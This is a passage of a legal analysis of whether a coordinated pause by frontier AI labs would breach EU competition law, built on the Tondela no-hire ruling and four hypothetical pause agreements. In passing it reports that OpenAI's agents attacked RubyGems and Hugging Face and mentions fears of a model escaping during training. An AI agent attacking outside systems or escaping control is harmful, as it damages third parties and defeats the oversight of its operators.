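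The level of the threshold matters too. If the labs chose one that no advanced model could meet for the next year, they would in effect have agreed to a one-year pause. The Court addressed a similar problem in *Super League*, where it said that a governing body may not set conditions that are practically impossible for a rival to meet.

The labs also could not use good safety tests to protect an unrelated restriction in the same agreement. Under *ROGON*, a court that reaches the Wouters exception separately assesses each set of provisions with a distinct aim or effect, unless splitting them would be artificial. If an agreement combined safety tests with a general cap on computing power, the labs would have to justify the cap separately, and they could lose the cap but keep the tests.

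## The 2026 judgment on football clubs' no-hire agreement during the pandemic

A court is most likely to sympathise with rivals who act together in an emergency for a reason other than profit. Portugal's football clubs were in that position in April 2020, when they agreed not to hire certain players during the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Court of Justice ruled on their agreement on 30 April 2026 in *CD Tondela and Others*, its first ruling on a stand-alone no-hire agreement, according to Ashurst.

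### What the clubs agreed

The Portuguese league suspended its season on 12 March 2020, with ten fixtures still to play in each of the top two divisions. In Wolters Kluwer's *No-Poach Agreements and the “by object” v “by effect” Clásico*, Friedrich Preetz explains why this worried the clubs. About a third of the players had contracts that expired on 30 June, the season's original end date, and the remaining matches might have to be played after that date. Clubs that had lost their income might also stop paying wages, which would give players grounds to leave. Richer clubs could then hire those players and finish the season with stronger teams.

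The league and the players' union began negotiating on 21 March. By 7 April they had agreed that contracts should run until the last match, whenever that was, but they had not agreed on pay cuts. That day the First Division clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract unilaterally because of the pandemic or the longer season. Some Second Division clubs joined them a day later. So a player whose club stopped paying him because of the pandemic could leave, but no participating club would hire him.

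Seven weeks later, on 26 May, the Portuguese competition authority suspended the agreement for 90 days. The league and the clubs accepted this. In June the league and the union wrote the contract extension into their collective agreement, which obliged clubs to keep paying the players. The season was now due to end on 2 August, while the no-hire agreement was still suspended.

In April 2022 the authority found that the agreement restricted competition by object and fined the participants. The league and many of the clubs appealed to Portugal's specialist competition court. That court thought a no-hire agreement would normally be a restriction by object, but it considered the aims of this one "ambivalent" and asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

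### The Advocate General's Opinion

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised the Court in May 2025 that this agreement was not a restriction by object. MLex's *FIFA, Portuguese clubs can justify ‘narrow’ exceptions to EU competition law* (2025) reports that he relied on the agreement's specific objective, its limited scope and the exceptional circumstances. However, CMS's *AG Emiliou considers no-poach agreements between competitors* quotes his general view that no-hire agreements between competitors have "all the characteristics" of a restriction by object unless they are ancillary to a legitimate transaction.

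Monti sets out the economic reasoning in *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements* (Wolters Kluwer). If rich clubs had bought poor clubs' best players before the final matches, the results would have been predictable. Supporters, sponsors and broadcasters would have lost interest, and clubs and players would have earned less. Emiliou also criticised the authority for not explaining how the agreement had harmed consumers.

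Monti and Preetz both objected to this approach. In their view, harm to competition for workers is enough to establish a restriction under Article 101(1), and any benefits to football as a whole should be considered under Article 101(3). The same objection would apply to labs that wanted a court to weigh lost competition between AI models against public safety.

### What the Court held

The Court largely agreed with the authority about the agreement's content. The clubs had given up deciding for themselves whether to hire a group of players, and recruitment is essential to competition in top-level sport. In paragraph 53 the Court called this a "manifest restriction". It compared no-hire agreements to the sharing of sources of supply, one of the Treaty's examples of restrictive agreements, because they divide workers among employers. They also weaken workers' bargaining power and can indirectly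 affect their pay. But under paragraph 56, an agreement's content alone does not justify finding a restriction by object, even if agreements of that type generally restrict competition by object.

The context was more favourable to the clubs. They compete for players, sponsors and ticket sales, but they also need each other, because a league only works if enough clubs take part on reasonably equal terms. Because of the pandemic, nobody knew when the season would resume or end, and if players could move freely in the meantime, the teams that finished it might be very different from those that started it. The Court held in paragraph 74 that an event like the pandemic does not in itself justify an exception to Article 101(1). The Portuguese court still had to take the pandemic's consequences for football into account.

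The Court then held that the Portuguese court could "validly find" that the agreement had two objective aims (paragraph 86). It sought to restrict competition for players, which was anticompetitive, and to keep squads stable so that the season could resume fairly, which was favourable to competition. In paragraph 87 the Court added that this is "fundamentally different" from a case where competitors combine an anticompetitive aim with legitimate aims that are "neutral from a competition standpoint".

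The Court left the Portuguese court to decide whether the agreement was a restriction by object. It told that court to classify the agreement as one unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context makes clear why that would be wrong (paragraph 89). A court that rejects that classification therefore has to give precise reasons based on competition.

If the Portuguese court finds that the agreement restricts competition by effect but not by object, it will then consider the Wouters exception. The Court held in paragraph 95 that this exception covers any coordination between an association and its members, whatever its form. It rejected the argument of the authority and the European Commission that the exception covered only rules in the form of a decision by an association. The Court also accepted that fair and regular sporting competitions are a legitimate public-interest objective.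 It left the Portuguese court to examine whether the agreement was suitable, necessary and proportionate, which that court had already doubted.

Under these holdings, neither an emergency nor a public-interest aim by itself changes an agreement's object. The clubs' arguments succeeded to the extent they did because the emergency had disrupted competition between the clubs and because one of the agreement's aims was to preserve that competition.

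### How commentators read the judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), said that the agreement "can potentially be compatible with EU law". Several law firms had a different emphasis. Hogan Lovells' *After the whistle for no-poach agreements* concluded that the Court had broadly confirmed the Commission's hard line on such agreements. Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) rejected the idea that the Court had created an "emergency exception".

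De Bandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)* reads the ruling more generously, as allowing a restriction by object to be compatible with Article 101 if it also pursues a pro-competitive objective. This goes slightly too far. Under the judgment, a pro-competitive aim can help show that an agreement is not a restriction by object. If a court still finds that it is one, only Article 101(3) can exempt it.

Derecho Mercantil España's *Tondela Ruling* (2026) complains that the Court now prohibits cartels unless they are "benign cartels". It compares the Court's treatment of the pandemic to a state bailout, in which a government suspends the normal rules so that a market can recover as soon as possible. It also doubts the value of restricting competition between clubs to keep a league balanced, because it considers European leagues without such restrictions more competitive than American ones. In Wolters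 Kluwer's *The Tondela Judgment*, Monti writes that three teams have won all but two Portuguese championships since 1936.

#### How closely an authority must look at the context

Under paragraphs 46 to 48, an authority can examine the context briefly if the conduct is particularly harmful, as with market-sharing cartels, but must examine it more closely for other conduct. The Court did not say which examination a no-hire agreement needs. Clifford Chance thinks it needs the closer one, which would explain why the Court discussed football and the pandemic at such length. Competition Bulletin's *Tondela* (2026) says the Court apparently treated the agreement as particularly harmful but still believed its context could keep it from being a restriction by object.

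This matters to AI labs because the Court lists limits on production capacity among the particularly harmful cartels. If Clifford Chance is right, an authority could put a joint pause in that group and say little about the danger that led to it, whereas under Competition Bulletin's reading the labs could still insist on a detailed examination. The labs can also cite paragraph 49, where the Court said that in both cases the context may show that conduct is not harmful enough to restrict competition by object.

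Monti sees no benefit in having two groups. He would prefer a sliding scale, on which an authority needs more evidence about the context when it is less clear that the agreement does harm.

Competition Bulletin also warns that a detailed look at context "could cut both ways". An authority that studied the AI market closely might find that a few labs make most of the progress at the frontier, which would make an agreement between them look worse.

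#### Whether neutral aims count at all

Paragraph 87 is the most important passage for AI labs, and its meaning is disputed. Clifford Chance reads the case law as making competition-neutral aims "simply irrelevant" to whether an agreement restricts competition by object. Competition Bulletin writes more cautiously that such aims would be irrelevant or at least less relevant.

The more careful reading fits the text better. The Court distinguished the two situations but did not say what follows from a neutral aim, and in paragraph 50 it repeated only that legitimate objectives "are not decisive". A court could therefore mention a safety aim when explaining what an agreement is for, but it would find it hard to reject the "by object" label on that aim alone, because paragraph 78 requires a competition-based analysis.

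Monti questions whether pro-competitive aims can be distinguished from public-interest objectives at all. The Court treated stable squads as a pro-competitive aim when it discussed the agreement's object and as a public-interest objective when it discussed the Wouters exception, but he sees no difference between the two descriptions. He also points out that the Court did not explain what follows if a court finds a pro-competitive aim, or whether it still matters at that stage that the parties could have achieved the aim in a less restrictive way.

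### The competition that a pause would protect

The clubs stopped competing for certain players so that they could go on competing on the pitch, in the matches that spectators and broadcasters pay for. A joint AI pause would not protect another form of competition in this way. The labs would stop competing to build better models, which is their main form of competition, and the benefit would be public safety.

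That benefit is probably neutral in the Court's sense, although it would be far more valuable than a fair end to a football season. *Tondela* therefore offers more support for the less important aim. This odd result follows from limiting the by-object analysis to competition and leaving other public interests to later stages.

Labs could argue that a pause keeps competition fair, but this is difficult because the Court relied on features peculiar to sport. Clubs need a certain equality of opportunity, since a league table means little unless the results are comparable. Labs might reply that one that tests its models for three months may lose customers to one that tests for a week, just as a poor club might have lost players to a rich one, and that a pause stops careless labs from exploiting this. However, the market for AI models does not depend on equality between labs, and a company that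 launches first is normally doing what competition law is meant to encourage. If the faster lab has broken a safety law, the authorities can enforce that law against it.

Labs could also argue that safety is part of a model's quality. They could draw on Monti's criticism, because if stable squads can be both a pro-competitive aim and a public-interest objective, perhaps safer products can be too. The argument would be strongest for an agreement that directly improves what customers receive. A pause only gives labs time, and they would have to explain how they would use it and why they could not do the same work while competing.

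### Rivals without a league

The clubs made their promise as competitors, as AI labs agreeing to pause would, and this similarity counts against the labs. The Court refused to equate the promise with a sports federation's rule, and it cited the Irish beef case for the principle that each company must decide its own policy independently (paragraph 71).

The reasoning that helped the clubs applies less well to AI labs. A football club needs opponents, whereas labs share only an interest in avoiding an accident that would damage all of them. Companies in many industries, including airlines and drug makers, could claim a similar interest. If that were enough, the Court's reasoning about football would apply to a large part of the economy.

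### An outside emergency with an end in sight

The pandemic came from outside football. The World Health Organization had declared it, and Portugal was in a state of emergency when the clubs acted. AI labs would be responding to a danger that their own products create. In most versions of a joint pause, they or their evaluators would also decide when that danger was serious enough to justify pausing, so a court would have less independent evidence that the emergency was real.

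A more important difference is the effect on competition. Matches had already stopped when the clubs made their agreement, which was partly meant to let normal competition resume. AI labs are still competing, and their agreement would itself stop them. The cases would be closer if governments ordered several labs to shut down their models after an accident, and those labs then agreed not to take each other's customers until all of them could return to the market. The labs could argue, as the clubs did, that an outside event had interrupted competition and that they wanted it to restart on fair terms. But they would still have agreed to divide up customers, which is a classic cartel.

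A time limit would help labs only a little. The clubs' announcement contained no end date, though its wording tied it to the pandemic and the extended season. Emiliou treated the agreement's limited scope as a point in its favour. The Court did not treat short duration as a separate reason to find no restriction by object, and in the Irish beef case it had held that time limits did not cast doubt on the anticompetitive object. The period mattered in *Tondela* because it was linked to the aim. Squads had to stay stable only until the last match. A pause that ends when labs have fixed a particular fault would have a similar link, unlike a six-month pause whose length was chosen because it seemed reasonable.

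### A regulator in the room

The president of the Portuguese league attended the clubs' meeting, and the league announced the result. The league is a private association, but it regulates professional football under powers delegated by the national federation. The Court noted that the league may have supported and even endorsed the agreement, and asked the Portuguese court to check this (paragraph 72). Monti criticises the Court for not explaining why the president's presence matters. It might show that the agreement served football as a whole, or it might matter only for deciding who was responsible for the agreement.

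The league's involvement matters more clearly under the Wouters exception, because paragraph 95 refers to coordination between an association and its members. Labs that acted through an industry body could cite that passage directly, but those that signed a contract among themselves would have to rely on *ROGON*.

An industry body set up by the labs would still lack the league's regulatory role. Emiliou suggested in *ROGON* that public authorities must have given a body its public-interest task or accepted that it regulates itself, although "simple tolerance" could be enough. Monti objects in his post on the Opinions that the condition means nothing if a government can satisfy it by staying silent. On Emiliou's approach, labs could argue that governments have known about their safety commitments for years without objecting. A court might well reply that tolerating each lab's own safety policy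 is different from accepting that labs may set a common pace.

In March 2020, the European Competition Network, which brings together the Commission and the national competition authorities, issued a joint statement acknowledging that businesses might need to cooperate during the pandemic, as Emiliou (2025) recounts in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 15 May 2025*. Emiliou thought the statement might support the clubs' belief that some cooperation was necessary. Monti disagreed, because a non-binding statement that cooperation may be needed does not relax the test of necessity. The statement did not stop the Portuguese authority from acting against the clubs two months later.

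AI labs have less than this to rely on, because the EU antitrust chief's September remarks, reported by Law360, point towards competition in AI rather than a joint slowdown. If the Commission said it saw a need for temporary coordination, the labs would have a stronger argument on necessity, but they would still first have to address whether their agreement restricts competition by object.

### Less restrictive routes

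The clubs had alternatives to the no-hire agreement. The contract extension that the league negotiated with the union covered the contracts due to expire on 30 June, and players kept their pay. FIFA proposed on 7 April that national associations should be able to move the dates for registering players, and on 23 April the Portuguese government authorised sports associations to change their rules for the season. The federation might have used that power to prevent late transfers without an agreement between the clubs. The clubs were also due to finish the season while their agreement was suspended, which suggests that they could do without it.

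In the clubs' defence, most of these measures were not in place on 7 April, when the clubs did not know whether players would start to leave. The union's agreement to extend contracts also did not cover a player who left because his club had stopped paying him. But the clubs probably should not have been able to hold such a player to his contract, since the Court named unpaid wages as a valid reason for a player to leave during the season (paragraph 85).

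AI labs also have alternatives, since each can pause alone, share test results, or support a law that binds every developer. The labs would answer that pausing alone achieves little if rivals carry on, and that legislation may come too late. This is a serious argument under the Court's test, because an alternative counts only if it is less restrictive and equally effective (paragraph 98). That argument favours a short agreement that ends once a public authority has decided what to do.

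The Court's test is still stricter than the one Emiliou proposed. According to Monti, Emiliou would have left associations some discretion and not required them to choose the least restrictive measure. After *Tondela*, labs cannot count on that discretion and would need evidence that less restrictive alternatives had failed or would fail.

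## How an authority could tell a safety aim from a commercial one

AI labs would have to prove that the danger they fear is real, whereas the Portuguese clubs did not have to prove that the pandemic was. The labs would also have to show that their agreement responds to that danger rather than to the cost of competing. Even Ibáñez Colomo, who argues that a legitimate aim can keep an agreement out of the by-object category, expects companies to support that aim with evidence. If Clifford Chance is right that competition-neutral aims don't affect whether an agreement falls into that category, the labs would still need much of the same evidence to seek an exemption.

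The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem of proof in June 2024 in *Servier*, a case about patent settlements between drug makers. Ibáñez Colomo explains in *Key takeaways from the Servier saga* (Chillin'Competition, 2024) that the analysis starts from a "candidate object", the reason for suspecting the agreement, which in *Servier* was collusive market sharing. The next step is to check the suspicion against the evidence. The Court did this by again using the *Generics* test of whether the payments had any other explanation.

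An authority would suspect that a joint pause was meant to limit output, and the labs would say it was meant for safety. Taken literally, the *Servier* question favours the labs, because one genuine alternative explanation would be enough. But the Court developed it for patent settlements, which are usually lawful, unlike agreements between rivals to produce less. The Court also held that an agreement's formal features cannot save it, so calling a pause a safety standard would not help.

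Ibáñez Colomo reads *Servier* as abandoning the idea, from *Generics*, that benefits to competition can cast doubt on a by-object finding. He considers this a minor change because, in his view, the question has always been what explains the agreement. On his reading, labs should concentrate on proving why they agreed to pause rather than measuring what the pause achieved.

### Whether the restriction fits the danger

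An authority would begin with the text of the agreement. In *Tondela*, the European Court of Justice accepted that the Portuguese court could infer the anticompetitive aim from the content of the clubs' agreement. The clubs' other aim emerged from the circumstances, above all the suspended season and the expiring contracts. The text of a pause agreement would show the restriction just as plainly. To show a safety aim, the labs would need similar facts from outside the agreement, such as a dated incident or a test that a particular model had failed.

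A cartel can also start within a genuine public-interest project. Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever began coordinating prices for washing powder while working through their trade association to improve the environmental performance of detergents. According to Wired-Gov's *Antitrust*, which reprints the Commission's 2011 press release, the cartel covered eight countries and lasted about three years. The Commission said the environmental objective "did not require them to coordinate prices", but it did not call the project a sham. It fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315.2 million.

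An authority could compare each clause of a joint pause agreement with the agreement's stated aim. Suppose tests show that a new model could guide a novice through making a virus. Stopping work on models with similar skills in biology would address that danger, but stopping work on video generators or agreeing on subscription prices would not.

A restriction can also be too narrow. If labs fear that a model will escape during training or speed up the development of its successor, delaying only the public release doesn't address either danger. The delay would still protect each lab from the risk of a rival launching first, which makes a commercial explanation more likely.

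Labs should also exchange only the information they need to address the danger. In its 2021 letter to the carmakers, the European Commission's competition department accepted talks about building a network for refilling AdBlue, as long as the companies shared the data needed to estimate demand only in anonymised and aggregated form. An evaluator could similarly tell the labs how many models had failed a test without naming the models or revealing their launch dates.

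### What the documents could show

Companies sometimes argue that their talks were technical and had nothing to do with competition, as the carmakers did about exhaust cleaning. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* recounts that the Commission pointed to their advertising, which promoted cars on environmental performance, and to internal documents that treated refilling the exhaust-cleaning fluid as relevant to customers. The competition department accepted talks on common refill warnings because it saw no sign that customers chose a car for its warning system. AI labs could hardly argue that the pace of new models has nothing to do with competition, since they promote each release as better than the last.

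The most useful documents would show why the labs chose particular terms. If a safety team asked for three months to fix a fault, and the finance department extended the period to nine because a new data centre would open then, the extra six months would have a commercial explanation. A risk assessment written before the talks would help the labs more than one commissioned after an inspection.

The Commission obtains such documents through inspections and from companies that confess. Henkel revealed the washing powder cartel in 2008 and paid no fine. Procter & Gamble and Unilever cooperated after the inspections that June, and the Commission cut their fines by 50% and 25%, then by another 10% each for settling. Labs in a secret pact would have a similar incentive to hand over each other's messages.

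Without such documents, an authority may be unable to prove that companies agreed to a delay. The Commission also accused the carmakers of delaying the introduction of particulate filters in new petrol models between 2009 and 2014, according to Auto Express' *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen probed by EU over emissions collusion*. This allegation was closer to an AI release delay than the AdBlue agreement was, but Ashurst notes that the Commission dropped it for insufficient evidence. Similarly, late model launches by several labs don't prove that the labs agreed to delay. A signed pause would prove the agreement, and the dispute would then be about its purpose.

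### What the sceptics suspect

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission has also questioned the labs' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

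Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, raise the sceptics' most concrete suspicion, which is that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend their investment. A joint pause would let each lab postpone some spending on computing power without worrying that a rival would use the time to pull ahead.

The leaders might also want to protect their position. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes the market for general-purpose language models as an oligopoly dominated by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites the investor Mary Meeker, who argued in 2025 that any competitor with enough resources quickly copies an innovation. A lead in this market therefore tends not to last, but a pause that also bound the followers could preserve it.

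Other critics warn that the safety push is meant to sideline US companies outside the leading group that favour more open-source models (Hallas, 2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*). Wimbish and Dayen see signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already putting "cartelization" into practice by setting up a standards body to regulate themselves. Madhavi Singh raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, an exclusive consortium that Anthropic formed to find and fix security flaws with its Claude Mythos model. She wants regulators to make sure it does not become a front for a cartel.

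These critics have identified plausible motives, but a lab that is short of money would benefit from a pause whether or not its fears about safety were justified. The motives give an authority reason to look closely at an agreement without establishing what the agreement is for.

### What the labs would lose

A pause would also cost the labs revenue from the models they held back, and the rapid copying that Meeker describes would help any developer outside the pact catch up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Felstead adds that each participant would have a huge incentive to defect and gain market power.

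Lost sales are weak evidence of a safety aim, however, because members of an ordinary output cartel also sell less. They expect higher prices or lower costs to make up for the lost sales. An authority would therefore want to know whether the pause was profitable. Suppose a lab gave up €2 billion in sales but saved €3 billion on training. The pause would make commercial sense even if there were no danger. If the lab saved only €500 million and gained nothing else, safety would be a much better explanation.

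The parties to an agreement could have different aims. A cap at the size of today's largest models would favour the leader. A rule that stopped each lab only when its own model reached a dangerous level would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. If the leader proposed the second rule, that would be much better evidence of a safety aim than if it proposed the cap.

### Terms that would support the labs

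Labs could answer some of these suspicions by designing the agreement so that the leading labs bear most of the burden. They could also publish the trigger thresholds before they know whose model will fail. If they choose a threshold after seeing the results, an authority may suspect that they picked it to stop a particular rival or to justify a pause they already wanted.

Independent evaluators would help an authority tell the two aims apart if the labs could not pick lenient ones or overrule them. Their power to end a pause matters as much as their power to start one. If they reported that a fault was fixed and the labs stayed paused anyway, the stated danger would no longer explain the restriction.

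Open membership has mixed effects. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has asked the US agencies to confirm favourable treatment for safety-standardisation projects that remain "open and nondiscriminatory". Openness addresses the concern that leading developers will shut smaller ones out of useful work. But a pause with more members also removes more competition, and a small developer gains little from the right to join an agreement to stop. It would be better to give every developer access to the tests and findings without requiring any to join the pause.

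An authority would also need technical evidence linking the test to the feared harm, because none of these terms would prove that the danger exists. A lab could follow published triggers exactly even if the underlying test measured something harmless.

### What US antitrust experts think

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on whether existing law could handle agreements among AI companies to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, or whether an exemption or guidance was needed. The experts answered under US law, which has no direct equivalent of the Wouters exception.

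Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One thought the US courts' "rule of reason" could deal with legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns within existing law. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep their models safe. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance risked "a slippery slope".

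Contributors disagreed most sharply about whether safety should count at all. One objected to offsetting a loss of competition with benefits of another kind, citing the US Supreme Court's judgment in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. Felstead explains that the engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act.

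That objection is weaker in the EU because of the Wouters exception, but the warning about safety as a pretext applies equally in both systems. A Mercatus Center comment to the US agencies describes many benefits of collaboration between AI companies, but even it treats restricted output and suppressed innovation as harms to look for.

### What is already public

Some public facts support the labs' account of the danger. Wimbish and Dayen, although sceptical of the slowdown, mention reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. They also mention Anthropic's statement that it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. Limits on agents' access to outside systems, or on dangerous help with biology, would address such incidents more directly than a general cap on computing power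 would.

The labs' employees have raised concerns too, and The AI Daily Brief lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a letter asking the US to help pace development. This makes it harder to dismiss the safety concern as a commercial pretext, but a request for government help is weak evidence of the purpose of any private agreement.

Anthropic's decision to delay its own training is stronger evidence of a safety aim, because it did not depend on rivals doing the same. But an authority will also ask why the labs need an agreement if one of them could pause without it. Sam Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public this year, which he attributed to safety, is more ambiguous. The company gave up a chance to raise money, but a sceptic could say that its finances made this a bad time to sell shares.

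The labs' requests for legal clarity can also be evidence of either a safety aim or a commercial one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic was already calling for guidance on safety coordination, well before the September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could breach antitrust law. Companies planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to ask. But Amodei publicly requested a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Law360 reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. An authority would want to know why safety conversations required the broader protection.

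The most important evidence is not public. The labs have not published a joint pause agreement that sets out what would trigger a pause, the membership rules and the conditions for resuming work, so nobody can yet compare its terms with the danger. Outsiders also lack the minutes of the labs' private talks, their forecasts of what a pause would save, and the launch plans they would have followed without one. The plaintiffs in California may obtain some of these documents if the court lets their case proceed.

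## Four possible agreements put through the test

No lab has published a joint pause agreement, so the four agreements in this section are hypothetical. The same four imaginary labs sign each one. These labs make most of the advanced general-purpose models that European customers buy, compete mainly on how capable their newest model is, and sincerely fear an accident. A few smaller developers do not sign.

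1. A release delay: each lab launches its next flagship model three months later than planned. Nothing triggers the delay.
2. A compute cap: for one year, no lab may use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations in a single training run. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication, and 10²⁷ is a one followed by 27 zeros.
3. A withheld capability: no lab gives the general public a model that can break into a defended computer network on its own. Each lab may still supply that capability to security professionals it has vetted, and the labs compete on everything else.
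4. A test-based pause: an independent evaluator runs a published test on every new model. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other labs stop work on similar models until the failed model passes.

No court has classified an agreement like any of these, so the answers are predictions. They assume that a court would follow *Tondela* and look for reasons based on competition.

### The release delay

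The release delay is the easiest of the four to classify as a restriction by object. Its content is a promise to supply later, and nothing else in the contract explains that promise. The labs don't have to test their models during the three months, and a lab could spend the time on marketing and still comply. The context strengthens the case, because these labs' customers care most about the newest model.

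Hua and Belfield list paying a competitor to delay a launch among the restrictions by object. The four labs don't pay each other, but each gets its rivals' promise to wait, which may be worth as much as a payment. Suppose they had planned to launch in March, April, May and June. If the agreement delays each launch by three months, they still launch in the same order.

In the labs' defence, three months is a plausible time for testing a finished model, and each lab may want to take that time but fear falling behind if the others don't. The agreement also only delays customers' access to a model. A court might hesitate to find a restriction by object because it has no experience of such delays in AI. But labs that wanted time for testing could have agreed to test their models and let each lab choose its own launch date.

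Even the more lenient analysis that Hua and Belfield apply to research partnerships would count against the release delay. They see a problem where the partners could each have developed the technology alone, start cooperating when they are already close to launch, and leave no viable competitors outside the partnership. The release delay fully meets the first two conditions and may meet the third, depending on whether the smaller developers are viable competitors.

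The object label would almost certainly prevail. As in the Irish beef case, the labs' good reasons would have to wait for Article 101(3).

### The compute cap

The cap of 10²⁷ operations is roughly the size of the largest current training runs. OpenAI used nearly that many to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). Before that, the largest run known to the research group Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶. The cap is also a hundred times the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

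Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A lab that has just used 10²⁷ operations might therefore use 5×10²⁷ a year later, and the cap would limit it to a fifth of that.

The cap would affect other labs much less. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a company statement discussed in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. A lab that started at 10²⁶ and grew fivefold in a year would reach 5×10²⁶, half the cap. It would give up nothing that year by agreeing to the cap, and in return the biggest spender would stop pulling ahead.

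The argument for calling the cap a restriction by object starts from this lopsided bargain. Article 101(1)(b) mentions limits on technical development and investment, and the cap limits both for the lab most willing to invest. In the Irish beef case, a levy that discouraged the remaining processors from growing counted against the agreement, and the cap goes further by forbidding growth beyond a fixed point. It also applies to every large training run, whether or not the resulting model would be dangerous.

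The labs have a better answer here than for the release delay, because they can still train and release models and compete to get more out of the same computing power. If most Claude models needed a tenth of the cap or less, the cap leaves a lot of room. This argument is about competition, so a court could consider it at the object stage even if it ignored public safety there.

The same argument weakens the labs' safety rationale. If they can build much stronger models without exceeding the cap, it offers little protection against such models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes computing power as an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, partly because some uses of it contribute more than others and because tools such as web search add to what a model can do. Similarly, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As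 Measure of Intelligence*, says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently.

The labs would therefore have to argue both that the cap leaves competition largely intact and that it slows dangerous progress, and each claim weakens the other. The cap would probably count as a restriction by object, though this is less certain than for the release delay.

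Checking compliance creates a further problem. Hua and Belfield consider a lab's use of computing power commercially sensitive, because it is an essential cost and can reveal the lab's future direction. They suggest a third party collect the figures and pass on only anonymous totals. But a total would not show which lab had exceeded the cap, so the third party would have to tell the labs whether each had complied and nothing more.

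### The withheld capability

The labs have their best chance with the withheld capability, because they give up little competition. Breaking into someone else's network is a crime, and security professionals with a lawful use can still buy the capability from whichever lab offers the best terms. Everyone else can choose among four models that differ in price, speed, writing, coding and all other respects. The labs also save hardly any money, since they still train the models and pay for safeguards.

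This reasoning does not depend on the value of safety. A court can find that an agreement harms competition too little to be a restriction by object, even if Clifford Chance is right that competition-neutral aims are irrelevant to that classification.

An authority would answer that the labs have agreed on a feature of their products, as the carmakers did in *Car Emissions*. Some lawful customers would lose out, such as a small company that wants to test its own network but does not pass a lab's vetting. Hua and Belfield also warn that an industry norm against releasing certain products may be a restriction by object even if its purpose is legitimate, partly because the line between dangerous and harmless work is fluid and companies could move it to suit themselves. That line is hard to draw for network intrusion, because a model that helps a company find faults in its own software will also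 help an attacker.

The labs could reduce that risk with a precise definition, for example the ability to take over a specified test network without human help. Each lab would also need to vet customers itself. If the labs kept a common list of approved customers, they would be deciding together whom to supply, and a security company that one lab distrusted could lose access to all four labs.

Hua and Belfield suggest release to a trusted circle as a milder alternative to a ban when they discuss Article 101(3). Here it helps earlier, in deciding whether the agreement restricts competition by object, because it changes what the labs have promised. With that term and a narrow definition, the agreement would probably not count as a by-object restriction, though an authority could still examine its effects.

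### The test-based pause

If each lab had to stop only when its own model failed, the agreement would look much like a minimum safety standard, and a court would probably not classify it as a restriction by object.

The difficulty comes from the promise to stop similar models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) compares such a promise to a coordinated limit on output. He was writing about Alaga and Schuett's scheme, on which this example is loosely modelled.

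Suppose one lab's model passes the test in February, and a rival's similar model fails in March. The first lab has to stop. The rival has few engineers to spare and takes until September to repair its model. The first lab loses six months over a fault the test did not find in its own model. The rival has little reason to hurry, since nobody with a similar product can get ahead in the meantime.

The labs could reply that the test may have missed the same fault in the first model. That is a good reason to test it again, but not to make it wait for someone else's repairs. As drafted, the agreement would more likely than not be a restriction by object, although this is the least certain of the four answers. The labs could probably change that answer with one amendment that let every similar model resume as soon as it passed a new test.

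#### What the amendment would not achieve

The amended agreement would still not qualify for the easiest treatment of technical standards. Hua and Belfield explain that a standard with the potential to create market power normally stays outside Article 101(1) on four conditions:

- participants remain free to develop products that do not comply;
- all affected competitors can take part in setting the standard;
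- the procedure is open and transparent;
- everyone has access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A binding pause fails the first condition by design. According to Hua and Belfield, failing the conditions leads to an analysis of effects, unless the companies use the standard as cover for a cartel. The amendment would therefore spare the labs a finding of restriction by object, but not an analysis of effects.

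#### What the evaluator passes on

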